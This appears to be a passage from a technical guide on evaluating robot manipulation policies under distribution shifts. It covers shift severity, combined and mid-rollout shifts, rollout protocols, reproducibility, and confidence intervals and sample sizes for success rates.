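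An average gain can also come from different shifts, depending on the underlying model. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compared a method, JAM, with a baseline on 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks, using two underlying models. With Ovis-U1, JAM solved 71 camera tasks that the baseline failed, and the baseline solved 9 that JAM failed. With Wan, the camera counts were nearly even at 31 and 28, and the largest gain was on tasks with altered robot states, at 45 against 10.

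Training on one set of shifts does not necessarily help with another, either. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* includes a version of OpenVLA-OFT with additional training on LIBERO-Plus data. It averaged 59.2% under the fixed shifts, compared with 59.3% for a version trained jointly on the four original suites. Many LIBERO-Plus conditions are no longer shifts for the policy trained on LIBERO-Plus data.

### Setting the severity

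Zhou and colleagues measured success while moving the target object farther from its usual place. OpenVLA and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, dropped to zero success once the displacement exceeded 0.2 simulator units, whereas π0.5 kept some success up to about 0.4. A test at only 0.3 units would show π0.5 ahead, while a test at only 0.5 would show all three policies failing. A shifted slice therefore needs several severity levels, stated in physical units such as degrees or centimetres rather than with vague labels such as "moderate camera shift".

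Some factors have several parameters. A camera can turn, rise and move back, and a level has to combine these into one size. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, do this in a benchmark called LIBERO-CTRL by dividing each parameter's change $\Delta p_i$ by a fixed scale $\sigma_i$ and taking the length of the resulting vector:

$$u_i = \frac{\Delta p_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}.$$

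Their three levels are $r = 2$, $4$ and $8$. The scales are 3.48 degrees for turning the camera sideways and 6.4 cm for changing its distance. Turning the camera by 8.4 degrees and moving it by 20.5 cm gives $u = (2.4,\ 3.2)$, so $r = 4$, the middle level. Turning it by 13.9 degrees without moving it gives the same $r$.

Equal values of $r$ do not mean equal difficulty, because the scales for different factors were set in different ways. Those for the camera, lighting and sensors come from physical ranges chosen in advance. The scale for the starting pose comes from the spacing of LIBERO's own starts, and the one for the motors comes from the measured error in the gripper's path. At $r = 8$, a shift in a single parameter can mean turning the camera by 27.9 degrees, displacing the gripper by 20.6 cm or making the light four times as strong. The levels for language have no distance. The first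 replaces words, the second also rewrites parts of the sentence, and the third changes its overall form. At the highest level, the policy UniVLA succeeded in 3.8% of rollouts with a shifted camera and 88.8% with shifted lighting. These figures support a claim about 27.9-degree camera turns and fourfold light, but not the general claim that UniVLA is more sensitive to camera changes than to lighting changes.

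An evaluator could instead adjust each factor until a reference policy succeeds in, say, 60% of rollouts. The levels would then be equally hard for that policy across factors. Another policy's success rates would vary across factors simply because its weaknesses differ from those of the reference policy, so the evaluator would still have to report the physical size of each shift beside its level number.

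Like the slice labels, the shift levels should be final before anyone sees how the compared policies perform. Someone who knew the displacement results could choose 0.3 units to make π0.5 look good or 0.5 units to argue that no policy copes. Even someone acting in good faith might change a level at which every policy fails, because it looks like a mistake in the test. Sawada and Kasahara fixed all starts and shifts before they evaluated any policy. A pilot run can still help find levels that are neither too easy nor too hard, if it uses a policy outside the comparison.

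Checking that shifted tasks remain possible can let a policy's results influence which tasks are kept or changed. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes six rounds of review. In each round, reviewers watched two rollouts of π0.5 on every shifted task and corrected or removed invalid cases. This check was unusually thorough, but π0.5 is also one of the 17 evaluated policies. If reviewers looked more closely at the tasks it failed, the final set may favour it slightly. Simulator checks for reach, visibility and collisions avoid this problem, as does having a human operator complete the shifted task by remote control.

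### Several shifts at once

A robot moved to a new room may face an unfamiliar camera angle, different lighting and a different speaker all at once. LIBERO-CTRL tests whether results under single shifts predict results when those shifts are combined.

Sawada and Kasahara drew 10 of the 50 official starts for each of the 40 LIBERO tasks and assigned each start one shift in each of six factors (camera, lighting, starting pose, sensor, motors and language). This gave 400 matched configurations per severity level. Each policy ran every configuration seven times, once under each shift alone and once under all six together. Across three severity levels, this makes 8,400 shifted rollouts per policy. Another 2,000 unshifted rollouts bring the total to 10,400 per policy, or 62,400 for all six policies. The policies range in size from PredVLA, with fewer than a million parameters, to OpenVLA-OFT and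 UniVLA, with 7.5 billion each. RoboCasa-Shift also pairs unshifted and shifted rollouts, in kitchen tasks.

Three success rates summarise the matched rollouts. Let $Y_a(x)$ be 1 if configuration $x$ succeeds under shift $a$ alone, let $S_a$ be the average of $Y_a$ over all configurations, and let $Y_{\text{sim}}(x)$ be the outcome under all shifts together. Then

$$S_{\text{indep}} = \prod_a S_a, \qquad S_{\text{conj}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_a Y_a(x)\Big], \qquad S_{\text{sim}} = \mathbb{E}[\,Y_{\text{sim}}(x)\,].$$

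The independence prediction $S_{\text{indep}}$ is the product of the success rates under each shift alone, assuming that different shifts cause failures at unrelated starts. The observed conjunction $S_{\text{conj}}$ is the share of starts that succeed under every shift alone. The simultaneous rate $S_{\text{sim}}$ is the success rate in rollouts with all shifts applied at once.

Suppose we run the cup task from ten starts with a moved camera, with new lamps and with both.

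| Start | Camera alone | Lamps alone | Both changes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | success | failure |
| 2 to 7 | success | success | success |
| 8 | success | failure | success |
| 9 | failure | failure | failure |
| 10 | failure | success | failure |

Each change alone leaves 8 successes in 10, so $S_{\text{indep}} = 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. Seven starts succeed under both changes separately, so $S_{\text{conj}} = 0.70$, which is higher than $S_{\text{indep}}$ because start 9 fails under each change. Seven starts also succeed with both changes together, so $S_{\text{sim}} = 0.70$, but they are not the same seven. Start 1 fails only under the combination, which Sawada and Kasahara call an emergent failure, and start 8 succeeds despite having failed with the new lamps, a compensated success. These two differences cancel in the average, so combining the changes seems to have no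 effect when only $S_{\text{conj}}$ and $S_{\text{sim}}$ are compared.

The same cancellation appeared in the experiment. At the lowest level, 29.0% of UniVLA's starts changed outcome between the conjunction and the combined shift, but the net difference was only −4.0 points (95% interval −10.0 to 2.25). The intervals come from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole tasks. For OpenVLA-OFT at the middle level, 13.5% of starts were emergent failures and 13.75% were compensated successes. VLA-JEPA at the middle level had the largest share of changed outcomes, 34.5%, and its net loss of 11 points was clearly distinguishable from zero.

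Some of these changes may be chance. A policy that succeeds at random in 95% of rollouts under every condition, single or combined, would succeed in all six single-shift rollouts for $0.95^6 = 73.5\%$ of starts. Combining the shifts would have no effect on this policy, yet 28.8% of starts would change outcome. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the tests for the three policies that sample their actions at random, and the rates of emergent failure and compensated success moved by less than three points. Random flips would also recur at a stable rate, so the repeated tests don't rule out chance. UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT do not sample their actions, so their figures need another explanation, perhaps that a slight change in the images can change the outcome of a borderline rollout in either direction.

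The direction of the changes is more informative. In the imaginary case, compensated successes outnumber emergent failures by 25.2% to 3.7%, because succeeding six times in a row is harder than succeeding once. VLA-JEPA at the middle level shows the reverse, with 22.75% emergent failures and 11.75% compensated successes, and the imbalance persisted in the repetition. For this policy, the combination is harder than one would expect from the separate shifts. The experiment combined all six shifts and tested no smaller combination, so which of them interact is unknown.

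*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports a far steeper fall. Five policies had success rates between 69.6% and 99.2% under two shifts applied separately, but between 9.2% and 12.9% under both together. If the effects of the two shifts were independent, OpenVLA-OFT would have succeeded 66% of the time, but its observed rate was 12.5%. The paper concludes that robustness to single shifts is not additive. But the benchmark has eight test tasks, and a policy that always solves one and never solves the other seven would score exactly 12.5%. It would be odd for five quite different policies to score so close to this value without a shared cause. Before attributing the drop to the policies, one would want to see the results for each task and evidence that the other seven can still be solved under the combined shift.

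### Changes during the rollout

All the shifts so far are in place before the arm moves. People also push objects aside and knock cameras while a robot is working, and these cases need their own slice. The evaluator has to record the initial condition, what changes, by how much, and which event triggers the change.

*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses 8,000 pairs of rollouts to test changes that occur during a rollout. One rollout in each pair proceeds undisturbed. The other replays the same actions until the gripper comes near the relevant object, and then one of eight events occurs, such as a moved target, a shifted camera or a new obstacle. Because both rollouts begin the same way, any difference in outcome arises after the event. However, even the undisturbed rollouts start from shifted conditions, which are taken from LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO.

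The success rates of all fourteen policies fell by between 11.0 and 25.7 percentage points. MolmoAct2 fell from 80.3% to 66.9%, and π0.5 from 79.7% to 65.7%. SmolVLA had the smallest drop, but it started from only 26.1% in undisturbed rollouts, and the events turned 56.1% of those successes into failures, compared with 20.8% for MolmoAct2. Moving the target was the most damaging event for eleven of the policies.

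Action chunking delays a policy's next observation, so slow reactions could explain the gap between disturbed and undisturbed rollouts. Zhang and colleagues varied how often four of the policies received new images, and the gap stayed at least 11 points in all 18 settings.

A change partway through a rollout can reduce success less than the same change from the start. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,000 camera cases for three policies with the original view, with the new view from the first image, and with the new view only after the trigger. X-VLA succeeded in 68.2%, 1.3% and 12.4% of these rollouts, respectively, and π0.5 in 79.5%, 51.3% and 55.3%. A late shift leaves the robot with the progress it made under the original view. Severity also mattered. With the camera shift reduced to a quarter of its size, X-VLA succeeded in 36.0% of rollouts when the shift was present from the start and 51.7%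 when it came after the trigger, which would have been hard to predict from the full-strength test.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests 17 policies on 20 kinds of change during the rollout, which lowered their scores by 26.5 points on average, and by 16.7 to 32.5 points for individual policies. It also pairs some of these changes with shifts of the same kind made before the rollout began, and the results show that the effect of timing depends on what changes. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of rollouts when the target location was changed beforehand and 29.2% when it moved during the task. For camera changes, it succeeded in 6.3% when the change was made beforehand and 60.8% when it happened during the task. The paired changes may differ in size, so these gaps can't be attributed to timing alone, but they are large enough that neither type of test can replace the other. The policy rankings also differ,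 with LingBot-VA first on average for changes during the rollout but third for shifts fixed in advance.

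## Running rollouts so that slices and policies can be compared

Two success rates are comparable only if their rollouts differ in the policy alone or in the shift alone. Physical robot experiments can't meet this condition exactly, because sunlight changes, objects wear and operators get tired. A good protocol keeps these unwanted differences small and spreads any that remain evenly across policies and slices. Most of the steps below come from Kress-Gazit and colleagues.

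The Toyota Research Institute later applied them on a large scale. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu et al., 2025) compared policies pretrained on many tasks with single-task policies, under familiar and shifted conditions. The team planned 50 physical or 200 simulated rollouts for each combination of task, policy and condition, and reported 1,800 physical and over 47,000 simulated rollouts in total.

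### From the success criterion to the log

A written success criterion stops scorers from settling doubtful cases one by one, perhaps in favour of the policy they prefer. The rule for ending a rollout can also change the result. At Toyota, operators of the physical robots ended a rollout only if the robot had succeeded, behaved dangerously, or stopped making progress, while the simulator stopped every rollout at a fixed time. In a task where the robot turns a mug right side up, all policies did better on the physical robot than in simulation. When the researchers cut the physical recordings at the simulator's time limit, the success rate fell to a similarly low level. A tight time limit can distort a comparison of slices in the same way, because rollouts that a shift has only slowed down may be counted as failures.

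People make scoring mistakes even with written criteria. A second group at Toyota rescored about 27% of nearly 2,700 physical rollouts and disagreed with the recorded success label in 2.31% of them. That much disagreement matters when two policies' success rates differ by two percentage points, but hardly matters when they differ by 20.

Matched initial conditions prevent one policy from getting easier starts than another. In the shirt-folding trials, where success depended mainly on the starting arrangement, both policies ran equally often from each one. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also describe a bowl-pushing test in which the bowl's starting positions varied from policy to policy. Three policies succeeded in 18 of 28, 12 of 18 and 13 of 19 rollouts (64%, 67% and 68%), but because their starts differed, these similar rates don't show that the policies are equally good.

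Operators can match starts by laying the live camera image over a picture of the desired scene and moving the objects until the two line up. Barreiros and colleagues found that this works well for objects close to the table surface, but that tall objects look distorted when the picture has to fit several robot stations. Operators still misplaced objects, chose similar but wrong ones, or forgot one in a crowded scene. Saving an image of each actual start lets someone else find these mistakes without seeing the outcome.

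Matching the starts does not control for changes between sessions, such as the laboratory reorganisation after which shirt-folding policy A failed every time. If the experimenters had tested one policy before the reorganisation and the other after it, they would have mistaken the effect of the reorganisation for a difference between policies. Interleaving the policies prevents this error. At Toyota, the operator ran every policy once from a given start before moving to the next, in random order so that no policy always went first. With three policies and 50 starts, this makes 50 bundles of three rollouts. A change in the light halfway through the day then affects all three policies about equally.

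Slices need interleaving too. If the operator runs all clean rollouts on Monday and all shifted ones on Tuesday, any difference between the two days looks like an effect of the shift. Moving a camera before every rollout would take too long, but the operator can work in short blocks of equal length, ordered clean, shifted, shifted, clean. A steady drift over the session then affects both slices equally.

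The evaluator should not know which policy is running. Someone who expects the new policy to win may place the cup more carefully for it, or give it more time to recover from a mistake. Blinding is especially important where the evaluator decides when to stop a rollout, as at Toyota. A program can randomize the order and start the policies under neutral codes.

The people who recorded the demonstrations should not evaluate the policies. They know how to arrange a scene so that the robot succeeds, and they may do so without noticing. This could raise the clean success rate and exaggerate the drop under shift. The same person or group should run all the evaluations, so that standards don't vary between policies. Toyota partly relaxed the separation between demonstrators and evaluators by letting the original demonstrator choose the test starts for tasks with no simulated counterpart. All policies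 faced the same starts, so the comparison remains fair, but the absolute success rates may be too high.

Finally, a complete log prevents people from selectively leaving out rollouts. Suppose a policy succeeds in 12 of 20 cup rollouts and fails in 4, and the operator hits the emergency stop in the remaining 4 because the arm swings towards a lamp. Leaving out the aborted rollouts raises the success rate from 60% to 75%. Under a success criterion set in advance, an abort caused by the policy should count as a failure, while the operator should repeat a rollout interrupted by a loose cable. The log should include both kinds of stopped rollout and the reason for each stop.

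Barreiros and colleagues list the simulated rollouts missing from their results, some of which never reached cloud storage. Only 104 were missing, or 0.2% of the total, but 15 of them came from a single set of 200. If 148 of the remaining 185 had succeeded (80%), the success rate for all 200 could be between 74% and 81.5%. Such gaps do little harm if they are unrelated to the outcome, but they would bias the success rate if, for example, long failed rollouts produced larger files that were more likely to get lost.

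### How far a failed rollout got

Two policies can have nearly the same success rate but need different fixes. In a model evaluation report by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, one policy put an energy bar on a tray in 13 of 20 rollouts and another in 14 of 20. Six of the first policy's seven failures involved a missed grasp or a dropped bar. The second always picked up the bar, but in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else.

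Evaluators record this information by answering a rubric of yes-or-no questions during each rollout. In a pancake task, the weakest of three policies succeeded in only 4 of 23 rollouts. The rubric showed that this policy grasped both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23, but picked the pancake up in only 5. Evaluators at Toyota used similar questions to calculate the share of milestones that each rollout reached.

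Sensor data can replace some of the questions. Kress-Gazit and colleagues use signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about how signals may change over time. One rule for the bowl task requires the gripper to stay above a certain height whenever it touches something:

$$\Box\,\big((\text{contact} > 100) \rightarrow (z > 0.25)\big),$$

where $\Box$ means "at all times" and $z$ is the gripper's height. A program then computes how far each rollout was from breaking the rule. Rollouts without contact scored about 80, while those with contact scored about 0. The high scores therefore came from rollouts in which the robot never touched the bowl, so an average over all rollouts would have rewarded the policy that missed most often.

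### Matched pairs in a simulated kitchen

In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined matched starts with stage-by-stage measures in simulation. They tested the VLA policy GR00T N1.5 on long kitchen tasks included in its training data. After screening 16 candidate tasks, they kept 4 and ran 20 starts per task under each of 13 conditions (one clean and 12 shifted), for a total of 1,040 rollouts.

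The shifts covered four factors at three levels each. The researchers dimmed the lights to 80%, 60% and 40% of their normal strength, turned the external cameras by up to 2, 6 and 10 degrees, moved and turned the robot's base by increasing amounts, and blurred the images. They chose these levels without running any policy.

Each shifted rollout was paired with a clean rollout that used the same task, scene and random seed. The seed determines the random numbers a program generates. GR00T uses these numbers to choose its actions, so without a shared seed its actions could differ even if nothing in the scene had changed. For the camera and the base, each start used one randomly chosen direction of displacement at all three levels, and only the size of the displacement increased.

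To measure progress, a program checked an ordered list of milestones. For the task of preparing a pan for soaking, the pan must be in the sink, then the sponge must be in the sink, and then the water must be running. If a rollout completes $m$ of $K$ milestones in order, its progress is $m/K$. A milestone still counts if the robot later undoes it. The fixed order can understate progress. For example, a robot that puts the sponge in the sink and turns on the water but never moves the pan scores 0.

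The table compares the 80 clean rollouts with their partners under each shift. The last column shows how many of the new failures occurred before the first milestone.

| Shift and level | Drop in success (points) | Success became failure | Failure became success | New failures before first milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting 1 | 1.3 | 7 | 6 | 0% |
| Lighting 2 | −2.5 | 5 | 7 | 40% |
| Lighting 3 | 2.5 | 10 | 8 | 50% |
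| Camera 1 | 0.0 | 4 | 4 | 25% |
| Camera 2 | 18.8 | 21 | 6 | 19% |
| Camera 3 | 13.8 | 18 | 7 | 28% |
| Robot base 1 | 7.5 | 14 | 8 | 14% |
| Robot base 2 | 15.0 | 19 | 7 | 32% |
| Robot base 3 | 26.3 | 24 | 3 | 33% |
| Blur 1 | 18.8 | 22 | 7 | 36% |
| Blur 2 | 51.3 | 44 | 3 | 59% |
| Blur 3 | 73.8 | 59 | 0 | 100% |

With the smallest camera turn, the outcome changed in 8 of 80 pairs, four in each direction, so the success rate stayed the same. Wang and colleagues treat these changes as sensitivity that the average doesn't show, but some may be due to chance, as in LIBERO-CTRL. Repeating the clean rollouts with new policy seeds would provide a useful reference. If about eight outcomes changed there too, the camera turn would have no more effect than changing the seed. Pairing did remove a lot of chance variation, since two unrelated batches with a 74% success rate would disagree on about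 31 of 80 starts.

The second camera level and the first blur level both lowered success by 18.8 points. Under blur, 8 of the 22 new failures (36%) happened before the first milestone, compared with 4 of 21 (19%) under the camera change, a difference that could easily be chance. The trend toward earlier failures as blur increases is much stronger. At the highest blur level, all 59 rollouts that had succeeded under clean conditions failed before the first milestone.

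Small counts also weaken the evidence that a larger shift can cause a smaller drop in success. GR00T succeeded in 44 rollouts at the second camera level and 48 at the third, and the intervals for the two drops overlap widely.

### When screening rollouts become the baseline

Screening tasks on clean performance makes sense because a low success rate leaves little room for a drop. Wang and colleagues first ran 10 clean rollouts per task, dropped tasks with three successes or fewer, extended the rest to 20 rollouts, and kept those with at least 12 successes. Two other policies, SmolVLA and π0, succeeded in only 1 and 2 of 40 clean rollouts, respectively, on the four selected tasks, so the study measures robustness only for GR00T, on tasks it already performs fairly well.

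A policy can also pass a threshold by luck. On a sink-rinsing task, GR00T succeeded in all of its first 10 rollouts but only 4 of the next 10. A policy with a true success rate of 50% succeeds in at least 12 of 20 rollouts about a quarter of the time, and its average score in those cases is 64%. If these rollouts also serve as the clean baseline, new rollouts will average 50% even under a shift that has no effect, and the evaluation will show a 14-point drop that the shift did not cause.

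The paper doesn't state whether the screening rollouts were also used as the clean baseline, but its results suggest that they were, or that the baseline repeated them with the same seeds. The four selected tasks had 15, 14, 16 and 14 successes in the screening, or 59 of 80, and the clean baseline also has 59 of 80. Independent rollouts would reproduce that total about one time in ten. Every rollout failed under the strongest blur, and the tasks lost between 70 and 80 percentage points, so their clean success rates ranged from 70% to 80%, as they did in the screening.

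Repeating the screening rollouts with the same seeds would carry over the same luck as reusing them. The resulting bias is probably small, because a large one would also produce a drop in success under harmless shifts, and the three lighting levels turned 22 successes into failures and 21 failures into successes. However, lighting left most outcomes unchanged, so the luck had few chances to even out. The safe procedure is to select tasks on one set of starts and measure the clean success rate on another, which would have required 80 more rollouts here.

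### Why the same seed can give a different rollout

Rollouts with the same seed can still differ, because the seed fixes only the random numbers. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and different processors may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the last digits. Since each action affects the next image, a rounding difference can grow during a rollout, especially when objects touch.

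Jiang and colleagues traced this process in a LIBERO task by changing only the CPU model. The simulated states differed from the first step onward, by an amount too small to see. The images differed from step 54, the actions from step 58 and the success signal from step 88. Across ten LIBERO tasks, the simulated states diverged in all ten, and the difference reached the images and actions in five. In CALVIN, changing the CPU altered none of 50 instruction chains, but changing the GPU altered the policy's first action. Control runs on the same machine produced identical recorded data. There were too few tests to estimate how often changing hardware turns a success into a failure.

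Jiang and colleagues distinguish four levels of reproducibility, from strictest to loosest:

1. Every simulated state, image, action and outcome is identical at every step.
2. Each rollout has the same outcome, even if the details differ.
3. The overall score is the same, though different rollouts may have succeeded.
4. The test follows the same documented protocol, and its results agree within sampling error.

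Both rollouts of a pair should run on the same machine with the same software, or a hardware difference could look like an effect of the shift. For tests in different laboratories, Jiang and colleagues recommend the fourth level as the standard. Physical robots can't reliably meet a stricter one, because no operator can restore a scene exactly. To let others check that it met the fourth level, a laboratory has to publish the outcome of every rollout together with the seeds, starting states, code version and hardware.

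## The confidence interval for one slice

Suppose an evaluator runs the cup task $n$ times within one slice and counts $k$ successes. The observed rate is $\hat{p} = k/n$. The true rate $p$ is the share of successes that an endless series of rollouts under the same conditions would give. If every rollout succeeds with probability $p$ and no rollout influences another, the number of successes $X$ follows the binomial distribution:

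$$P(X = k) = \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

All the intervals below rest on this formula, and the next section corrects them for rollouts that share causes of failure.

### Four intervals for the same count

The Wald interval, which most introductory textbooks teach, treats the observed rate as normally distributed around the true one and estimates the spread from the data:

$$\hat{p} \pm z \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96 \text{ for } 95\%.$$

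The square root is the estimated standard error. With 18 successes in 20 rollouts, it is 6.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from 77% to an impossible 103%. With 20 successes in 20, the estimated error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single value 100%, even though 20 successes don't prove that the policy never fails. *VoLo* (2026), which evaluates a robot system on 42 physical trials, cites the rule of thumb that $n\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$ should be at least 5 for this approximation, but 18 successes in 20 give only 1.8. If a policy's true success rate is 90%, Wald intervals from 20 rollouts contain that rate in only about 88% of tests.

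The Wilson interval calculates the standard error from each candidate for the true rate, not from the observed one. It keeps every $p$ for which the observed rate lies within $z$ standard errors:

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le z \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $p$, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

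For 18 successes in 20 rollouts, the Wilson interval is 69.9% to 97.2%. The lower end is 20 points from the observed rate and the upper end only 7, because the standard error is 10.3 points if the true rate is 69.9% but 3.7 points if it is 97.2%. A Wilson interval always stays between 0 and 100%. Its coverage, the share of repeated tests in which the interval contains the true rate, averages close to 95% but can be lower for particular true rates. For example, if a policy's true rate is 99.2%, coverage with 20 rollouts is only 85%, because a single failure lowers the upper end to 99.1%, just below the true rate.

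The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower end $p_L$ is the true rate at which $k$ or more successes would occur in just 2.5% of tests, and its upper end $p_U$ is the rate at which $k$ or fewer would:

$$P(X \ge k \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le k \mid p_U) = 0.025.$$

For 18 out of 20, the interval runs from 68.3% to 98.8%. As long as the binomial model holds, coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate is. This guarantee makes the interval wider, because 20 rollouts have only 21 possible counts and the method can't give exactly 95% coverage for every rate.

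A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the evaluator assumes about $p$ before the test, and updates it with the results. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, because the updated distribution, the posterior, is then also a Beta. With the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), the posterior is

$$p \mid k \sim \text{Beta}\left(k + \tfrac{1}{2},\; n - k + \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

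For 18 successes in 20 rollouts, the interval from the posterior's 2.5th to 97.5th percentile is 71.6% to 97.9%. Unlike the other three intervals, this one means that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in the range, given the prior. Its coverage in repeated tests is also close to 95% when averaged over true rates, but not at every rate. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) follows the Toyota team and uses a uniform prior, for which the posterior is Beta($k+1$, $n-k+1$) and the interval is 69.6% to 97.0%. With 20 rollouts, the choice between these priors moves the lower end by two points.

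| Method | 10 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 28–72% | 77–103% | 100–100% |
| Wilson | 30–70% | 70–97% | 84–100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 27–73% | 68–99% | 83–100% |
| Beta posterior, Jeffreys prior | 29–71% | 72–98% | 88–100% |

The choice of interval method hardly matters when a slice's success rate is near 50%. For rates close to 0 or 100%, which are common in clean slices, Wilson is a good default, and Clopper-Pearson is suitable when evaluators promise coverage of at least 95%. Evaluators should name their method and print the counts so that readers can calculate a different interval.

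### How many rollouts a slice needs

The half-width of an interval, half the distance between its ends, is greatest when the observed rate is 50%. The table shows the half-width in percentage points.

| Rollouts | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31.0 | 26.3 | 31.3 |
| 20 | 21.9 | 20.1 | 22.8 |
| 50 | 13.9 | 13.4 | 14.5 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| 200 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 7.1 |

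To find the number of rollouts for a chosen half-width $h$, we set the Wald half-width equal to $h$ and solve for $n$:

$$n = \frac{z^2\, p(1-p)}{h^2} \le \frac{0.96}{h^2}.$$

The number of rollouts needed for a given half-width $h$ is largest at $p = 0.5$. At that rate, a half-width of 10 percentage points needs about 96 rollouts and a half-width of 5 points needs about 384, so halving the width takes four times as many. With the Wilson interval at an observed rate of 50%, the number needed is $z^2/(4h^2) - z^2$, about four fewer.

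Assuming a 50% success rate is safer when planning rollouts for a shifted slice, because nobody knows its rate in advance. For an expected rate of 90%, the formula gives only 35 rollouts for ±10 points, which is too few if the actual rate is closer to 50%. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), a benchmark for VLA policies on a physical arm, puts the requirement for ±5 points at about 380 rollouts when the observed rate is 70%. The formula gives 323 at that rate and about 380 at 50%.

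For a fixed budget of 150 rollouts, the table shows how much dividing it into slices widens the Wilson intervals.

| Plan | Rollouts per slice | Half-width near 50% | Interval if 80% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slices | 150 | 7.9 points | 73–86% |
| Three equal slices | 50 | 13.4 points | 67–89% |
| Ten equal slices | 15 | 22.6 points | 55–93% |

Three slices still support useful statements. With ten slices, an observed success rate of 80% in one slice is compatible with a policy that fails there almost half the time and with one that rarely fails. There is also a chance of about 40% that at least one of ten separate 95% intervals misses its true rate, so the intervals need correction. A later section describes these corrections and intervals for differences.

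The slices don't need equal numbers of rollouts. If the decision depends mainly on the shifted slice, the evaluator could run 100 rollouts on it and 25 each on the clean and interpolated slices. For success rates near 50%, the interval's half-width is then 9.6 points for the shifted slice and 18.2 for each of the others. A strong policy's clean interval would be narrower because its success rate is far from 50%. For example, 24 successes in 25 rollouts give an interval of 80% to 99%. The evaluator has to choose the slices and this allocation before the test.

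For the simulation benchmark *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) ran each policy ten times on each of 120 tasks. They state that the 95% interval for a single task is about ±30 points near a success rate of 50% and ±19 points near 90%, and they call the rates for individual tasks coarse indicators. For conclusions about single tasks, they recommend at least 100 rollouts, which narrows the intervals to ±10 and ±6 points.

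Their figures match the Wald formula, which gives an interval of about the right width when the success rate is near 90%, but puts it too high. Adding 19 points to a rate of 90% gives an upper limit of 109%, which is impossible. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) includes a table of Wilson intervals that lists 60% to 98% for 9 successes in 10. This interval is about as wide as the Wald interval, but most of it lies below the observed rate.

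RoboLab's skill categories are between a single task and the whole benchmark in size, and they work like slices. The category for recognising size has six tasks and so 60 rollouts per policy. π0.5 succeeded in 30% of them, and the Wilson interval runs from 20% to 43% if the rollouts are independent. Five of π0.5's eight other category rates fall inside that range, so the middle of a ranking of its skills by these rates would be largely guesswork.

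### When a lower bound is enough

A two-sided interval shows how precisely a test has estimated a rate. Someone deciding whether to use a robot often needs to know something narrower, such as whether the policy succeeds at least 60% of the time under a particular kitchen's conditions. Only an overestimate could lead to a wrong approval, so the whole 5% error allowance can go to overestimates. This gives a 95% one-sided lower bound, which is higher than the lower end of a 95% two-sided interval from the same data.

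The calculation is simplest when every rollout succeeds. A policy with true rate $p$ succeeds $n$ times in a row with probability $p^n$. The 95% lower bound is the rate at which this probability is 5%:

$$p_L^{\,n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_L = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 20 successes in 20 rollouts, the one-sided lower bound is 86.1%, compared with 83.2% for the lower end of the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval. Gao and colleagues express this as an upper bound on the failure rate, which is 13.9% after 20 rollouts without a failure and 5.8% after 50, or roughly $3/n$. A policy would need 59 successes without a failure to show a true success rate above 95% in this way.

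The evaluator has to choose between a one-sided and a two-sided interval before seeing the results. An evaluator who plans a two-sided interval, finds its lower end just under the required rate and then switches to a one-sided bound has raised the risk of a wrong approval from 2.5% to 5%. The evaluator must also fix the number of rollouts in advance. If someone runs a second batch whenever the first misses the threshold and reports only the better one, a policy whose true rate exactly equals the threshold passes nearly 10% of the time instead of 5%.

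Showing that a policy is bad requires an upper bound on its success rate. A low lower bound isn't enough, because it may only mean that the test had few rollouts. A general description of a slice needs both bounds.

### Tight lower bounds and tests in new environments

Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, developed lower bounds for robot tests in which every rollout is expensive. They start from the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, which is unnecessarily low because the count of successes moves in whole steps. To smooth out the steps, they add a random number $U$ between 0 and 1 to the count, so that $T = k + U$. The bound is then the value of $p$ that satisfies

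$$P(X \ge k+1 \mid p) + (1 - U)\,P(X = k \mid p) = 0.05.$$

The randomized bound equals the Clopper-Pearson bound for $k$ successes when $U = 0$ and the one for $k + 1$ when $U = 1$, so it always lies between the two. The randomness makes its confidence level exactly 95%, and no other valid bound at that level is closer to the true rate on average.

Vincent and colleagues measure this closeness by the expected shortage, the average amount by which the bound falls below the true rate. Since the expected shortage depends on the unknown true rate, they report its worst case, which is 11.8 percentage points for 50 rollouts at 95% confidence. Their software takes any two of the confidence level, the worst-case shortage and the number of rollouts, and calculates the third.

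Because the bound depends on the random draw $U$, two laboratories with identical results can report different bounds, and someone could redraw $U$ until the bound clears the threshold. A laboratory can prevent such redrawing by publishing $U$ before the test. Randomizing also raises the bound only slightly at the sample sizes in the paper's physical tests. For 38 successes in 50, the randomized bound falls between 64.0% and 66.2%, depending on $U$. Clopper-Pearson always gives 64.0%, which any reader can check, so it is more practical for most slice reports.

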